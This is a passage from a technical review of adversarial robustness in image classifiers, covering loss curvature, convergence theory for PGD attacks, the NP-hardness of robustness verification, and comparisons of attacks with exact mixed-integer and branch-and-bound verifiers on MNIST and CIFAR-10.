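|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' published network | 45.92% | 44.54% | 1.38 |
| Adversarial training, retrained | 53.96% | 48.79% | 5.17 |
| TRADES, retrained | 50.46% | 49.48% | 0.98 |
| LLR | 52.99% | 51.13% | 1.86 |

The longer untargeted attack seems to account for only about half a point of the 5.64-point drop. The rest came from targeting each wrong class in turn, which can help even against a linear classifier. The drop therefore isn't good evidence that the gradients were masked.

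A large drop isn't typical of adversarial training, either. Mądry and colleagues' published network and the TRADES network both lost less than the LLR network. Something about Qin and colleagues' retrained version probably made it more vulnerable to MultiTargeted. Its smooth units probably weren't the cause, because another of their adversarially trained networks used ReLU units and lost 5.45 points.

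### Measuring curvature

A different approach is to measure how quickly the gradient changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) studied the Hessian of the loss in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. The Hessian is the table of the loss's second derivatives with respect to every pair of pixel values, so for a CIFAR-10 image it has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along 3,072 perpendicular directions, positive where the loss bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards.

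Exact second derivatives would miss the effect of crossing between a ReLU network's regions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore compared gradients a small distance h apart along a direction z:

Hz ≈ [ ∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x) ] / h

This includes the changes of slope at any joins between the two points, so it can detect bending that a derivative at a single point cannot.

They started with an ordinarily trained network and trained it for 20 more passes through CIFAR-10 on adversarial images. Averaged over 100 test images, the curvature fell sharply. The effect on attacks with a budget of 4 was just as clear:

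| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial fine-tuning | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Before fine-tuning, 20 steps of PGD lowered accuracy by 37.8 points more than FGSM did. After fine-tuning, the difference was 4.1 points, and 7 steps were enough to produce nearly all of it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the fine-tuned network as more robust but, in a sense, easier to fool, because simple attacks work almost as well on it as complex ones.

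They also measured how closely the gradient lined up with the direction of greatest curvature, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel). The average was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. It would be exactly 1 in a two-class linear classifier, because the loss curves only along the gradient. The fine-tuned network therefore seems to behave much like such a classifier near each image. If its greatest curvature is positive, as their theorem assumes, the loss bends upwards along the gradient, which is the opposite of concave.

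Upward curvature helps the attacker. Suppose the loss has to rise by c to change the model's answer, its gradient has length g, and its curvature along the gradient is ν. If that is also the direction of greatest curvature, the smallest change that fools the model has length

(g/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1 )

With g and c both equal to 1, the attacker must move a distance of 1 when the curvature ν is near 0, but only 0.5 when ν is 4. The formula uses Euclidean distance and treats the loss as quadratic, so it only approximates an attack within a box.

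They also trained networks by penalizing curvature instead of using attacked images, a method called CURE. A wide CURE network had 41.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Running PGD for 40 or 100 steps lowered the CURE network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and its accuracy under SPSA, a gradient-free attack, was 44.5%. Qin and colleagues later attacked a published CURE network with MultiTargeted and reduced its accuracy to 37.6%. Reducing curvature therefore gives much of the benefit of adversarial training. It also produces the same kind of plateau, and some further failures appear only when the attack's objective changes.

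### What a larger budget changes

How close the loss is to linear depends on the size of the box. For a smooth loss, the change predicted by the gradient grows in proportion to the budget, while the error due to curvature grows roughly with the square of the budget. Raising the budget from 4 to 16 makes the predicted change 4 times as large and the error about 16 times as large. The network's loss would have to curve less for the network to remain equally easy to attack.

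Adversarial training makes a network more linear mainly within the training budget. Roth and colleagues compared a network's internal features with a linear prediction at increasing distances from CIFAR-10 images. In adversarially trained networks, the prediction stayed accurate up to about the training budget, even in the direction of an attack. The linear regions around test images were also larger than in an ordinary network, but those around random points far from any real image were not. An attack with a larger budget may therefore reach areas that training did not make more linear.

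Qin and colleagues' method, LLR, did much worse with a larger budget. On ImageNet with a budget of 4, LLR with 2-step training was 47.0% accurate under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. With a budget of 16, LLR needed 10 steps and reached only 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was also lower, at 51.2% compared with 64.1% for adversarial training. These tests used 1,000 images. Qin and colleagues suspect that 16 is too large a budget for the task because the attack can visibly alter an image, in one case erasing the kerb beside a bobsled.

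*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* also shows one-step training falling behind in its results for budgets from 4 to 16. Each CIFAR-10 network below was tested with AutoAttack at the budget it was trained with.

| Training method | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 12 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 68.0% | 48.4% | 34.8% | 24.5% |
| FGSM with a random start | 67.4% | 43.3% | 25.8% | 12.9% |
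| FGSM with stronger noise | 66.6% | 49.0% | 39.5% | 35.0% |

The first two rows fit the idea that a single step becomes a worse guide as the budget grows. The third row does not, because the single step did better than 10-step PGD at every budget above 4 when more noise was added before it. A method's accuracy at a large budget is therefore a poor measure of how curved its loss is.

Studies of the "loss landscape" often vary the network's weights instead of the image, so their results don't describe how the loss changes as an attacker alters the image. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, found that larger budgets led to sharper minima with respect to the weights and made training harder. Kanai and colleagues' analysis suggests that flattening the loss around each image can make it rougher as the weights vary.

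Liu and colleagues prove that above a certain budget, the optimal linear classifier under adversarial training gives every image the same scores. The loss around each image is then flat, so every attack converges immediately. Flatness and early convergence are therefore not enough to show that a model is useful.

### Measurements from recent years

A flatter loss does not necessarily close the gap between weak and strong attacks. The newer paper *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* proposes a training loss that discourages large changes in the class scores. Training with it generally lowered the largest Hessian eigenvalue, averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. With 10-step adversarial training, it raised accuracy from 53.0% to 54.6% under 10 steps of PGD and from 48.3% to 49.9% under AutoAttack, so the gap stayed at 4.7 points.

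Accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack both rose by 1.6 points, so the gap between them stayed at 4.7 points. Running PGD for 50 steps with 10 restarts lowered accuracy by only about 1.2 points compared with the 10-step attack, with or without the new loss. Most of the gap must come from other differences between AutoAttack and PGD, such as how AutoAttack chooses its target class. Once a network's loss is fairly flat, reducing its curvature further may do little to help PGD find the failures it misses.

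ELLE, another measure of linearity, needs no gradients. As *SORA* (2026) describes it, ELLE picks two random points in the box and a third on the line between them, then squares the difference between the loss at the third point and a straight-line estimate from the other two. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) applied it to 10,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 4. The average for an adversarially trained network was 0.0000082, about a hundredth of the figure for ordinary training. Taking the square root gives a typical error of roughly 0.003 in the loss.

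Such a small number is weak evidence about attacks, since random changes to an image usually have almost no effect on a classifier. Qin and colleagues' γ is a better guide because it is defined by the worst point in the box, although it is harder to compute.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tested linearity by comparing the directions of one-step and 10-step attacks on a network partway through one-step training. Their cosine similarity was 0.82 while the network was robust, and fell to zero within 100 batches as the robustness disappeared. However, Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, concluded from experiments on a simple network that high linearity might be enough to prevent such a collapse but is not necessary.

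None of these measurements directly tests whether the loss is roughly concave. ELLE squares the difference from a straight line, and γ takes its absolute value, so both discard the sign. The sign matters because a concave loss always lies on or above the line between two points, and a convex loss on or below it. Researchers could keep the sign in ELLE without extra computation, and sampling along the path of an attack would show which way the loss curves there.

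## What has been proved about the convergence of attacks

Researchers have proved that attacks converge in several settings, but no proof shows that PGD finds the worst case on a trained deep network. Some results prove only that an attack reaches a point where no small change to the input improves it. Others assume a concave loss, study networks with random weights, or cover only the attack used in training. Hardness results explain why stronger theorems are missing. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can find the worst case for every ReLU network.

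### What gradient ascent guarantees

The most general result assumes only that the loss is smooth, meaning its gradient changes at a limited rate from point to point. Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* that projected gradient methods then improve steadily and converge to a first-order stationary point. For an attacker, this is a point where the gradient predicts no increase in loss from any allowed move. It may be the highest loss the attacker can reach, a lower peak, or a saddle point, where the loss is highest along some directions and lowest along others.

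The standard attack doesn't meet even these conditions. The result covers small steps along the gradient itself, whereas PGD on images uses only the gradient's sign and usually has a fixed step size. The gradients of ReLU networks also jump where their linear pieces meet. The cycles that Doldo and colleagues observed are one consequence.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, from 2026, proves a limit on how far an attack can climb. Suppose the paper's smoothness condition holds, so that the gradient changes at a rate of at most K. If the attack takes T steps of length at most α, and the gradient has length Gₜ at step t, the loss rises by at most

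α(G₀ + G₁ + … + G_{T−1}) + TKα²/2

With 100 steps of length 0.01, gradients of length 0.1 and K = 1, the loss can't rise by more than 0.105. Small gradients therefore limit how much an attack can raise the loss. But this bound applies to a single path, so it doesn't show that the loss is equally flat along every other path.

### How FOSC measures convergence

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a way to measure how close an attack is to a stationary point. Their First-Order Stationary Condition, or FOSC, is the largest further gain that the gradient predicts for any allowed move. Let δ be the attack's current change to the image, g the gradient at the altered image, and d any other allowed change. Then

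FOSC = max over |d| ≤ ε of (d − δ)·g

Since δ·g doesn't depend on d, only d·g needs maximizing. Each pixel adds most to d·g when it moves the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, and it then adds ε times the gradient's absolute value. This gives

FOSC = ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …) − δ·g

For example, with two pixels, a budget of 8 and a gradient of (0.5, −0.2), the first term is 8 × 0.7 = 5.6. If the attack has changed the pixels by (8, −8), δ·g is 4 + 1.6 = 5.6 and FOSC is 0. If it has changed them by (8, 4), δ·g is 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 and FOSC is 2.4. All of that 2.4 comes from the second pixel, whose change could still go from 4 to −8, for a predicted gain of 12 × 0.2 = 2.4.

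FOSC is zero when the gradient is zero, or when every pixel with a nonzero gradient has reached the limit of the budget in the direction the attack pushes it. It stays above zero if a pixel keeps jumping over its best position. For example, with a budget of 8, a pixel that jumps between offsets 4 and 6 adds 4|g| to FOSC at offset 4 and 14|g| at offset 6, where g is the pixel's gradient at that offset. An attack can therefore end in a cycle with FOSC well above zero.

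When the loss is concave, FOSC is an upper limit on how much further the attack could raise it, because a concave loss never rises by more than its gradient predicts. A value of zero then proves that the attack has found the worst case. A convex loss rises by at least as much as predicted, so FOSC is only a lower limit. In Gowal and colleagues' V-shaped example, FOSC is zero at both ends of the range, although the attack succeeds at only one of them.

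### What FOSC showed in experiments

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD and a budget of 8, then attacked test images with the same method. They sorted the attacked images into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. Average loss rose and accuracy fell as FOSC decreased across the groups.

They also followed 20 randomly chosen images through the attack. FOSC fell towards zero as the number of steps increased, while the losses levelled off at widely different values. This is consistent with the narrow band of final losses that Mądry and colleagues found, since they compared many runs on the same image. Some images are harder to attack than others, and FOSC removes that difference. It measures only how much predicted gain is left, so a value near zero doesn't show how high the loss is or whether the image has a higher peak elsewhere.

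Wang and colleagues trained networks against attacks of 10 to 40 steps and found very similar robustness. Each step was a sixth of the perturbation budget, so 12 steps were enough to cross the box of allowed perturbations from any starting point. Once the attack could reach the edge of the box, extra steps helped slightly or not at all, much as Qin and colleagues found.

The step size mattered more. Steps of a half or a quarter of the budget gave the most robust networks and final FOSC values closer to zero, but the distributions of the final loss were almost the same for every step size. Steps of an eighth of the budget gave the worst results. Wang and colleagues describe this attack as having 20 steps in one place and 10 in another, and 10 steps of that size can't cross the box, so the attack may have been weak because it couldn't move far enough.

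They also found that replacing PGD with the weaker FGSM for the first 20 of 120 passes through the data made the final network more robust. This led them to a "dynamic" method that stops the attack on each image once FOSC falls below a threshold, and lowers the threshold to zero as training proceeds. The table compares this method with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

| Network and training | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | Score gap, 30 steps |
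|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer, standard | 66.3% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| Eight-layer, dynamic | 72.2% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| Wide, standard (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide, dynamic | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

On the wide network, the gain was 2.9 points under cross-entropy PGD but 0.5 points under an attack on the score gap. Much of the apparent improvement therefore depended on the attack objective.

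### A convergence theorem that assumes concavity

Wang and colleagues proved that dynamic training converges if the loss's gradients change at a limited rate, the random choice of training images adds only limited noise, and the loss is strongly concave within the box. The last condition, which matters most here, means that the loss curves downward by at least μ everywhere in the box.

Let R be the average worst-case loss on the training images. Under these conditions, the squared length of R's gradient with respect to the weights, averaged over T weight adjustments, is at most

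4σ√(KΔ/T) + 2B²τ/μ

Here σ measures the noise, Δ is how far R starts above its minimum, and K is a smoothness constant that grows as μ shrinks. B is how fast the weight gradient changes with the image, and τ is the largest FOSC at which the attack stops. Longer training shrinks the first term but not the second. If B is 1 and τ is 0.01, reducing μ from 1 to 0.01 raises the second term from 0.02 to 2.

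The proof uses strong concavity to bound the distance between the attack's final point and the true worst case. A strongly concave loss has a single peak, and its slope grows by at least μ for every unit of distance from that peak. So if the remaining gain estimated from the gradient is at most τ, the peak is at most √(τ/μ) away. The gradient with respect to the weights is then similar at both points, so training on the attack's output works nearly as well as training on the true worst case.

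A ReLU network can't meet this condition, because its loss never curves downwards within a region where the network is linear. For a smooth network, near-linearity would make the bound weak. Qin and colleagues found that the loss typically stayed within about 0.1 of a straight-line prediction. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a corner of the box is 1.74 from a CIFAR-10 image, so a deviation of 0.1 would limit μ to about 0.07. An attack that stopped with a FOSC of 0.1 could be up to 1.2 from the worst case. Under standard training, more than 70% of the attacked training images had a FOSC of at least 0.1.

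Even when its conditions hold, the theorem shows only that training approaches a point where R has a small gradient. R could still be high there, and the result doesn't cover test images. The theorem also can't explain why PGD works, because it assumes strong concavity, which already rules out any peak below the worst case. Wang and colleagues describe the attacker's problem as typically non-concave. They suggest that it becomes more concave as the budget shrinks, but a smaller box only makes the loss inside it closer to linear, without changing the curvature at any point.

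*Amata* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2020) later reused the assumption to prove convergence for a method that begins with a few large attack steps and gradually moves to many small ones. In experiments, the method matched the robustness of ordinary adversarial training in a third to a half of the time. The bound contains the term 5B²D², where the paper defines D as the largest distance between an altered image and the original. A better attack doesn't reduce D, so the bound as stated doesn't improve when the attack converges more closely.

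### When an image has several worst cases

Strong concavity also ensures that each image has only one worst case, which matters for Danskin's theorem, the usual justification for training on attacked images. When several changes to an image are equally bad, a training step based on one of them can raise the worst-case loss, even if the attacker has found an exact worst case. Latorre and colleagues identified this problem in 2023, and *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* described it again in 2024.

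Suppose a model has two weights, and two changes to an image give the same loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (1, 2) for the first change and (1, −2) for the second. If training follows only the first gradient with a step size of 0.1, the weights move by (−0.1, −0.2). The loss on the first change falls by 0.5, but the loss on the second rises by 0.3, so the worst-case loss goes up. Moving the weights by (−0.1, 0) would have lowered both losses by 0.1. Mądry and colleagues found many peaks of nearly equal height in the loss, which suggests that near-ties may be common.

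An attack that misses the worst case can also mislead training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which a suboptimal solution produces a weight gradient of zero, so training stops even though the worst-case loss could still fall. Mądry and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee by applying Danskin's theorem to a smaller region in which the maximum that PGD found is the highest. Training then reduces the loss on the adversarial image PGD found, but not necessarily on a worse one elsewhere in the allowed region.

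### How a penalty creates concavity

Wang and colleagues say that their concavity assumption can be checked through a link to Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. But that work changes the attacker's problem. Instead of limiting the size of an alteration, it charges the attacker for it:

maximize L(x + δ) − γ·c(δ)

The cost c grows with the size of the alteration and has curvature of at least 1 in every direction, as half the squared Euclidean distance does. Subtracting γ times this cost from the loss lowers the curvature by at least γ. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds K, the penalized loss is concave when γ is at least K, and strongly concave when γ is larger.

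Suppose a change of δ to one pixel raises the loss by 0.1δ + 0.02δ², which is lowest at δ = −2.5. If δ must stay between −8 and 8, a gradient attack that starts below −2.5 ends at −8 and raises the loss by 0.48, while one that starts above −2.5 ends at 8 and raises it by 2.08. Replacing the limit with a penalty of 0.03δ², subtracted from the loss, changes the attacker's objective to 0.1δ − 0.01δ². This has a single peak at δ = 5, which gradient steps reach from any starting point if they are small enough.

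A hard limit can't have this effect because it doesn't penalize the attacker for moving within the box. The loss there keeps its original shape, including any valleys. Sinha and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the version with a hard limit "typically intractable" because the attacker's problem is generally non-concave.

The two versions are related, but this doesn't make the original loss concave. Sinha and colleagues show that limiting the average size of the alterations corresponds to choosing the best γ. An attacker under such a limit can leave some images alone and alter others more heavily, whereas the usual threat model limits every image separately. A large limit may also require a γ below K, and concavity is then no longer guaranteed. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes a heuristic when the limit is large, and in their tests it did worse than other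 heuristics in that case.

For small budgets, the penalty gives an upper bound on the average loss under any attack within the budget. If ρ is the largest cost allowed for any test image, the average worst-case loss is at most γρ plus the average of the penalized maximum. When γ is large enough, gradient ascent can compute that maximum to any desired accuracy.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on MNIST with smooth ELU units in place of ReLU. With γ set to about 0.37, the penalized loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. Their convergence theorem has the same form as the later one by Wang and colleagues, with γ − K in place of μ. A designer can make γ − K positive by choosing a large enough penalty, whereas μ depends on the network itself.

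*PAD* (2023), a method for detecting malware, also creates concavity by subtracting a penalty from the classifier's loss. The result is strongly concave if the weighted penalty curves upwards more than the loss can. The theorem again requires smooth models and applies to the penalized objective, not to the classifier's loss alone.

### Theorems for two-layer networks

Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved without assuming concavity that an attack converges. Their network has one hidden layer of softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU, and outputs a single number. The loss is the squared difference between the output and the target. The attack starts at a random point in a Euclidean ball around the input and takes steps along the gradient rather than its sign.

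The theorem requires random weights, a small enough ball and a very wide hidden layer. Under these conditions, an attack with a small step size η comes within order √η of a local maximum after order 1/η² steps, with high probability. If the step size also shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate, the attack converges to the local maximum.

The proof has two parts. Inside the ball, the gradient never vanishes, so every step raises the loss and the attack must reach the surface. Deng and colleagues show that there are no saddle points on the surface where the attack could get stuck, so it continues to a local maximum.

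A local maximum may still be far below the worst case. To address this, Deng and colleagues rely on Mądry and colleagues' observation that local maxima tend to have similar values. In their own analysis, the local maxima lie closer together when the inputs are on a smaller scale, which offers a partial explanation but does not prove that an attack finds the highest one.

The proof relies on properties of a wide hidden layer with random weights in a two-layer network, and the theorem doesn't rule out near-zero gradients or saddle points in deeper networks. Training also changes the weights, so Deng and colleagues describe their result as covering only the initial phase of adversarial training. The required width grows as the input dimension to the power 2.5, which for a CIFAR-10 image is about 520 million hidden units, before any constant factor.

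They also assume that the output never reaches its target anywhere in the ball. Without this assumption, the squared error could fall to zero where the output equals the target and rise on either side, so the attacker would have to choose whether to push the output up or down.

A polynomial number of steps can also be very large. To get 10 times closer to a local maximum, the attack in the theorem needs a step size 100 times smaller and up to 10,000 times as many steps, so the theorem doesn't explain why PGD often levels off within a few dozen steps.

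A more recent result changes the attack objective. For two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is again the true class's score minus the other's. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) criticizes attacks that maximize such a substitute for the error rate. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) reflect the loss about the origin to get −log(1 + eᵐ). This objective is concave in m and never exceeds the error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

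The reflected loss also avoids the vanishing gradients that can stop an attack on cross-entropy. When m is 10, cross-entropy has a slope of about −0.00005, while the reflected loss has a slope of about −1. Mianjy and Arora prove that PGD converges on the reflected loss for two-layer networks. For classes that a straight boundary can separate, they also bound the number of steps that the whole training process needs, for any width and any starting weights. Classes of photographs can rarely be separated this way, and the networks in use have many more layers.

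### Why no theorem can cover every ReLU network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof builds networks that encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true, and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all.

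The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a condition on q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise, and a ReLU unit computes the max. The network replaces q with 1 − q wherever a condition contains "not q", and its last layer adds the results. With 50 conditions, some input gives an output of 50 exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. Katz and colleagues add further units to handle inputs between 0 and 1. A fast method for checking every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

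Their result concerns general constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) extended it to the attacker's exact problem, showing that it is also NP-complete to decide whether any change within a maximum-norm budget alters the model's answer. Unless P = NP, PGD therefore can't be guaranteed to find the worst case in polynomially many steps on every ReLU network. A useful convergence theorem has to restrict the network, change the attacker's problem or guarantee something weaker than finding the worst case.

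NP-hardness does not establish how hard the problem is for trained networks, and Marro and Lombardi note that average-case results are very difficult to obtain. Some restricted models are easy to attack. For example, Marro and Lombardi cite an efficient algorithm for classifiers that compare a quadratic polynomial with a threshold. The algorithm either finds an adversarial input or proves that none exists.

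Marro and Lombardi also prove that robust training is harder than attacking, even for a single image, because the defender must find weights that withstand every change, while the attacker needs only one change that works. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, the defender's problem would remain hard even with an instant solver for NP problems. They think this helps explain why attackers have broken so many defences. It may be part of the reason, but a worst-case theorem can't show why those particular defences failed, and many of them had been tested only against weak attacks.

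### Guarantees against the training attack

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, avoid the attacker's problem altogether. They allow any attack during training and prove that a wide enough ReLU network learns to resist it. Let A be the attack, L_A the training loss on the images it produces, and L* the true worst-case loss. At some point during training,

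L_A ≤ (the smallest L* that nearby weights can achieve) + e

Here e can be any positive number, and "nearby" means within a fixed small distance of the random starting weights. The left side is the loss under the training attack, so a stronger attack could still produce a much higher loss. Gao and colleagues note that a stronger training attack gives a stronger guarantee.

The theorem even covers an "attack" that leaves every image unchanged, in which case it guarantees only that ordinary training reaches a low loss on clean images. A guarantee for the attack used in training may not hold for a stronger one. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network resisted FGSM but failed completely against PGD.

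Unlike the theorem by Deng and colleagues, this one allows many layers, but its conditions are also far from practice. The required width grows with the 16th power of the number of layers and the inverse seventh power of e. For 10 layers, an e of 0.1 and R = 1, where R sets the distance within which the weights are assumed to stay, that is about 10²³ units per layer before constant factors. The proof relies on the network behaving almost linearly in its weights at such widths. The result also applies only to training images.

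Other guarantees compare one attack with another. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) speeds up adversarial training of language models by running the attack on a smaller copy of the network with some neurons removed. Its theorem bounds how much less progress this attack makes than PGD on the full network. The bound depends on the product of activation and gradient for each removed neuron, combined by taking the square root of the sum of the squared products. Removing the neurons whose products are closest to zero therefore keeps the faster attack close to full PGD, but the theorem doesn't bound how far full PGD falls short of the strongest possible attack.

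## How close attacks come to the exact worst case

Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds an allowed change that fools the model or proves that none exists, which an attack cannot do. On the few small adversarially trained networks where verifiers have settled nearly every test image, attacks overestimated robust accuracy by less than one percentage point. For most other networks, verifiers can only give a range for robust accuracy, often a wide one.

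### Turning a network into a mixed-integer program

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) wrote the attacker's problem as a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. The limits on each pixel and the multiplying and adding in each layer are already linear, so only the ReLU units need an extra variable, a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off.

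Suppose a unit's input x stays between l and u for every allowed image. Its output y must then satisfy

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ x − l(1 − a),  a = 0 or 1

If l is −2 and u is 3, setting a to 0 gives y ≤ 0, which forces the output to be 0. Setting a to 1 gives y ≤ x, which forces the output to equal the input. A final condition requires some wrong class to score higher than the true one. Any solution is an adversarial image, and if there is no solution, the original image is robust.

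A unit needs an on-off variable only if its input can be negative for some allowed images and positive for others. Otherwise it is always on or always off. With k uncertain units there are up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns, so computation time can grow very quickly, as the hardness results suggest. The table shows three of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks with a budget of 0.1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The last network used certified training, which minimizes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss on attacked images.

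| Network | Units | Uncertain units (average) | Time per image (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, PGD training | 400 | 55 | 3.7 seconds |
| Convolutional, PGD training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 seconds |
| Convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 seconds |

Even 55 uncertain units allow about 4 × 10¹⁶ on/off patterns, but the solver can rule out large numbers of them at once. On the fully connected network, it settled at least half of the images without fixing any unit as on or off. For the hardest image, it had to work through more than 100,000 subproblems.

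### What PGD missed

For the fully connected network, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether an allowed perturbation could cause a misclassification on each of the 10,000 test images. The exact worst-case error was 9.74%, compared with 9.03% under PGD. The next table gives the same comparison as robust accuracy, along with results for the convolutional architecture.

| Training | Budget | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Exact worst case |
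|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, fully connected | 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% |
| PGD, convolutional | 0.1 | 99.04% | 95.90% | 92.79% to 95.79% |
| Certified, convolutional | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| Certified, convolutional | 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| Certified, convolutional | 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| Certified, convolutional | 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% |

PGD missed 71 vulnerable images on the fully connected network. That is only 0.71 percentage points of accuracy, but it is 12% of the 572 correctly classified images that an attacker could make the network misclassify. On the PGD-trained convolutional network, the verifier found 11 vulnerable images that PGD had missed and left another 3% of images undecided after 20 minutes each.

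The fully connected network may be unusually easy to attack because its training budget was 0.15, larger than the test budget. Tjeng and colleagues also used a penalty that pushes weights towards zero when training both PGD networks. They found that setting small weights to zero in another network made verification much faster, so these two networks may be easier to verify than most.

In the certified networks, PGD's error grew from 0.3 points at the smallest budget to 9.8 at the largest. These networks were trained without PGD, so they can't have overfitted to it. The increase is consistent with the earlier evidence that the loss is less linear in a larger box, but each budget also had its own network, so differences between the networks may have contributed.

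### Adversarial changes close to the limit

In an appendix, Tjeng and colleagues examined which images PGD missed. They computed the smallest adversarial change for each vulnerable MNIST image on the four certified networks, then ran PGD from a single random start. PGD was very successful when the smallest change was well below the budget, but its success rate fell sharply as that change approached the budget.

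Fewer starting points are likely to lead to an adversarial image when the smallest change that fools the model barely fits inside the box. If a much smaller change is enough, many larger ones usually work too, and more starting points lead to one of them. PGD fails from some starting points only if the loss also leads those runs elsewhere. On a two-class linear classifier, for example, it reaches the worst corner of the box from any start, even if only that corner is adversarial.

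Training could exploit this weakness. Suppose the budget is 0.3 and PGD finds an adversarial change of size 0.15. Training might remove every adversarial change within the budget, or it might only push the smallest one out to 0.29, where PGD often fails to find it. The training loss would fall in both cases, and a similar attack at test time would also miss the remaining change. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that someone could maximize the number of adversarial examples near the limit to build a network that only looks robust, but they do not show that ordinary adversarial training does this.

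*SoundnessBench* (2024) shows that networks can be deliberately trained to hide adversarial inputs. Strong attacks missed at least seven planted adversarial inputs in each of 22 of the 26 small networks. The missed inputs tended to lie very close to the decision boundary. The tasks are synthetic, so these results don't show how often normal training hides such inputs.

The benchmark is meant to catch faulty verifiers. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in that year's version had an adversarial input, so a verifier that reported a proof of robustness probably had a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) added a residual network to the benchmark.

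Even a correct proof may not cover the program that actually runs, because computers round numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes an MNIST network with 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Its designers built it to fail this way, so it is weak evidence about ordinary networks, but it shows that "exact" results depend on how the computer does the arithmetic.

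### Bounds from both sides

When a verifier can't resolve every image, the share it proves robust is a lower bound on the exact worst-case accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The gap between them consists of images that the verifier couldn't prove robust and the attack couldn't cause the model to misclassify. The verifier may have failed to prove that an image is robust, or the attack may have missed an adversarial example.

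Verifiers fall short mainly because they simplify the network to save time. When a ReLU unit's input could be either negative or positive, they often replace the unit with a region between straight lines. If the input ranges from −2 to 3, the upper line rises from an output of 0 to an output of 3, so at an input of 0 it allows an output of up to 1.2, although the true output is 0. These errors build up over the layers. A larger perturbation budget makes them worse because it widens the input ranges, and more of those ranges then include both negative and positive values.

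A method called branch and bound reduces the error by splitting the problem into two cases, one where an uncertain unit is on and one where it is off. The verifier discards a case once its bounds prove that the true class always scores highest there, and otherwise splits it again. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that the method also works with other kinds of unit, as long as the verifier can bound their outputs.

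*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduced a verifier called BICCOS. When BICCOS rules out a combination of on-off settings, it looks for a smaller combination that is already impossible and excludes that from the rest of the search. The table compares it with earlier verifiers on five adversarially trained networks, using 200 images for each. The budget is 0.3 for MNIST and 2 on the 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR-10.

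| Network | ERAN | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 44.5% | 71.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
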